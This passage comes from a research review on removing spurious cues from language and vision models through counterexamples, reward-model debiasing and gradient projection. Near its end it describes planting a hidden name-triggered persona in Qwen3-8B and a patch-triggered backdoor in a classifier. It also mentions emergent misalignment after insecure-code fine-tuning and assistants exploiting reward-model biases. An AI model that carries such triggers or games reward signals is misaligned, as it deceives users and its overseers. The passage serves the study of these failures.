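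The model's existing preferences made a large difference. Si and colleagues also tried to make the instruction-trained model label MNLI pairs by a feature other than entailment. Eight unambiguous examples raised its use of genre (government text or fiction) from 29% to 66%, but its use of word overlap only from 39% to 52%. Both models are several generations old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

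In *Chunky Post-Training*, putting examples of correct answers before a question about a real invention made Tülu 3 less likely to deny the invention. But unrelated examples also helped, as did examples of the unwanted denial. The researchers suggest that any added text moves the prompt away from the short format in which the model learned the habit. An improvement after adding counterexamples to a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from them, unless the comparison is with a control prompt containing as much unrelated text.

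### Cues outside the training set

McCoy and colleagues' experiments with withheld sentence patterns left it uncertain how widely a gain generalizes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on many more cues, using models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. For example, an umbrella in a sunny scene can lead a model to answer that it is raining.

To find misleading cues, the researchers collected 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and then human annotators narrowed these to 194 where a misleading cue seemed responsible. For each, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, all consistent with the correct answer. They kept the 124 cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. Each of these cues has one original question and ten synthetic versions.

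They then fine-tuned two models on about 70% of the cues and tested them on cues that the training data did not include. These are accuracies in per cent on the original questions for the unseen cues and on ordinary questions:

| Fine-tuning data | Unseen cues: Llama 3.2 | Unseen cues: Qwen2.5-VL | Ordinary: Llama 3.2 | Ordinary: Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
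| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 34.4 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
| Original questions with cues | 59.2 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Synthetic questions with cues | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| Synthetic and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

Training on the original questions, fewer than 90 examples, raised accuracy on unseen cues by 10 to 18 points. The much larger synthetic set roughly doubled accuracy. The equally large ordinary set helped far less, so extra training data alone doesn't explain the gain. These results are stronger evidence of generalization than most of the BERT experiments provide.

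Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of looking past a dominant cue to the whole scene. A simpler explanation is that they learned to avoid the most obvious answer. Guessing would get 41% of the questions right, so more than two in five must offer only two choices. On those questions, a model can find the right answer just by rejecting the obvious one. This rule would also explain why accuracy fell by 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually correct. Adding ordinary questions to the synthetic ones recovered about half of that loss but reduced the gain.

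In another experiment, the researchers kept the training set the same size and replaced more of its ordinary questions with questions about cues. Accuracy on unseen cues rose as the number of different cues increased. They take this as evidence that variety helps, but the share of counterexamples also rose, so the experiment can't show which change improved accuracy. Repeating it with a fixed number of counterexamples, drawn from either few or many cues, would help separate the two effects. The experiment also used images, and it is unclear whether training on a hundred textual heuristics would help with a new one.

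Prompting was less effective. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16% to 25%, and asking it to first look for misleading features raised its accuracy to 42%.

### Reward models

Developers often use a reward model to score an assistant's responses during training. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. If it follows a heuristic such as "longer is better", the assistant learns to write long responses, so a small error in the reward model can spread to the assistant.

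Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each, a language model rewrote responses to exaggerate the cue while keeping the content as similar as possible. Four reward models, three language models acting as judges, and people then compared the two versions. The models' preferences disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of the comparisons.

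The human-labelled training data contained some of these associations. When only one response in a pair used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. Yet the reward models' judgements about jargon differed from people's more than half the time, so a weak association in the data can accompany a much stronger preference in the model.

Counterexamples to a known cue also work for reward models. The researchers added pairs in which the exaggerated response was marked as worse and fine-tuned the reward models further. The gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated versions fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, while overall results on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

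Individual judgements improved less, with disagreement falling from 39.4% to 32.5%. A reward model can prefer lists as often as people do, but in the wrong cases. The added pairs all penalised the cue, although a list is sometimes the better format. Similarly one-sided counterexamples had already taught BERT to reject valid inferences.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a more balanced set of training pairs. For some pairs, a language model improves poor answers and worsens good ones, changing one relevant quality at a time. Other pairs contain two answers to a question that neither addresses, and are labelled ties. A reward model trained on these pairs should learn that bullet points don't make an irrelevant answer better. This design resembles adding entailed pairs to the subject-object swaps, so that the model can't succeed by penalising a whole type of response.

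*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reducing a single bias redirects optimisation pressure, so fixing one cue may increase reliance on another. That would seriously limit narrow augmentation sets, because training continues to reinforce any behaviour that earns a high score.

Another approach changes how the assistant learns from the scores. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses a small set of about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic information, with labels showing whether that information should affect the answer. Where it shouldn't, the method equalises the expected reward across the two prompts, rather than using the pairs as examples of good answers. This made responses more consistent and preserved their quality, whereas standard reinforcement learning perpetuated existing biases.

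### Removing an association without new counterexamples

Several recent methods try to remove a spurious association without changing the training examples. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where every training example shares an incidental property. That property pushes the model's weights in the same direction on every example, while the parts of the task push them in many different directions. The strongest single pattern in the overall weight change should therefore correspond to the shared property.

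Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally. For each matrix of weight changes, it finds the strongest pattern, described by two vectors *u* and *v* of length 1. It then discards the fine-tuned model and starts again, this time subtracting the pattern from every gradient *g*, the matrix that determines the next change to the weights:

*g* ← *g* − (*u*<sup>T</sup>*gv*)*uv*<sup>T</sup>.

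For example, if *u* and *v* are both (1, 0), the pattern is the top-left entry of the matrix, so a gradient with rows (5, 1) and (0, 2) becomes one with rows (0, 1) and (0, 2). Whatever the pre-trained model already encoded about the property remains, but fine-tuning can't strengthen it along that pattern.

This was tested on data known to have broad side effects. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code, for instance, also makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

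| Fine-tuning data | Side effect measured | Normal fine-tuning | With GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers to general questions | 59.1% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Right-leaning financial posts | Probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics | 47.3% | 39.7% |

GRASP kept almost all of what the first model had learned about writing insecure code. On the financial posts, it raised the quality of advice from 0.77 to 0.99 on a scale of 0 to 5. The model had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so GRASP recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

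The method is poorly suited to the overlap heuristic because full word overlap is so rare in MNLI that it is unlikely to produce the strongest pattern in the weight change. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' proof also assumes that the spurious part of the gradient is much larger than the task's average contribution. The method looks more useful for a persona or slant that runs through a whole dataset.

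Matton and colleagues remove the cue's influence when the model is in use. They have another model edit the input to give the cue each of its possible values, then average the predictions. For example, if a biography's content makes "attorney" 70% likely, a model trained with the 95% association gives "attorney" a probability of 98% with one gender and 11% with the other, by the equation above. The average is 54% whatever gender the biography originally had. This is lower than the correct 70%, but the method still ranks biographies correctly because stronger evidence raises both predictions.

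Simple averaging raised the score on reversed biographies from 0.271 to 0.913 for models trained on all the text, compared with 0.938 for balanced training. On maths it reached 0.700, slightly above the 0.688 for balanced training. It also helped models that had no task-specific fine-tuning, raising their maths score from 0.113 to 0.609. To use averaging, the user has to know the cue and be able to change it without changing the correct answer. This is easy when the cue is an opinion at the end of a prompt, but not when it is word overlap, because changing the overlap may also change whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

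*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also intervenes during use, in this case on reward models, targeting stylistic features such as length, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks. These methods offer an alternative to counterexamples when someone can identify the cue but can't retrain the model, or can retrain it but doesn't know the cue. They don't establish whether counterexamples are unnecessary in general.

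### Clean examples that sharpen a rule

Adding clean data doesn't always weaken an unwanted behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, it strengthened a planted habit of answering in German, and it had a similar effect in an experiment that trained Qwen3-8B to answer a user called Michael with obsolete bird names. After training on 600 such examples alone, the model adopted a nineteenth-century persona in about 8% of its answers to general questions from Michael. With 20,000 clean examples added, in which other users received modern bird names, the rate was 72% for Michael but stayed low for other users.

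The number of planted examples still mattered. With the same total amount of data but only 100 planted examples, another model showed the persona 8% of the time, compared with 77% when there were 600. The effect also occurs in models that aren't generative. A small image classifier was trained on 500 digits that had a white patch and the wrong label "7". Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised its error rate on other digits with the patch from 10% to 61%.

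The clean examples in *Homeopathic Learning* are not counterexamples to the rule that the model learned, although the paper appears to conflict with the idea of adding counterexamples. A counterexample to "behave this way when the name is Michael" would have to pair the name with a normal answer. The clean examples contradict only the broader rule that the task itself calls for the behaviour. Clean data closely matched to the planted examples had the strongest effect, while unrelated instruction data weakened the effect.

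These experiments create a new behaviour rather than remove an established heuristic, so it is untested whether clean data would sharpen something like the overlap heuristic in the same way. Tülu 3 still illustrates the risk, because adding ordinary questions in other formats could teach the model to associate denials with questions about when someone invented something. The examples that worked asked about real inventions in exactly that format.
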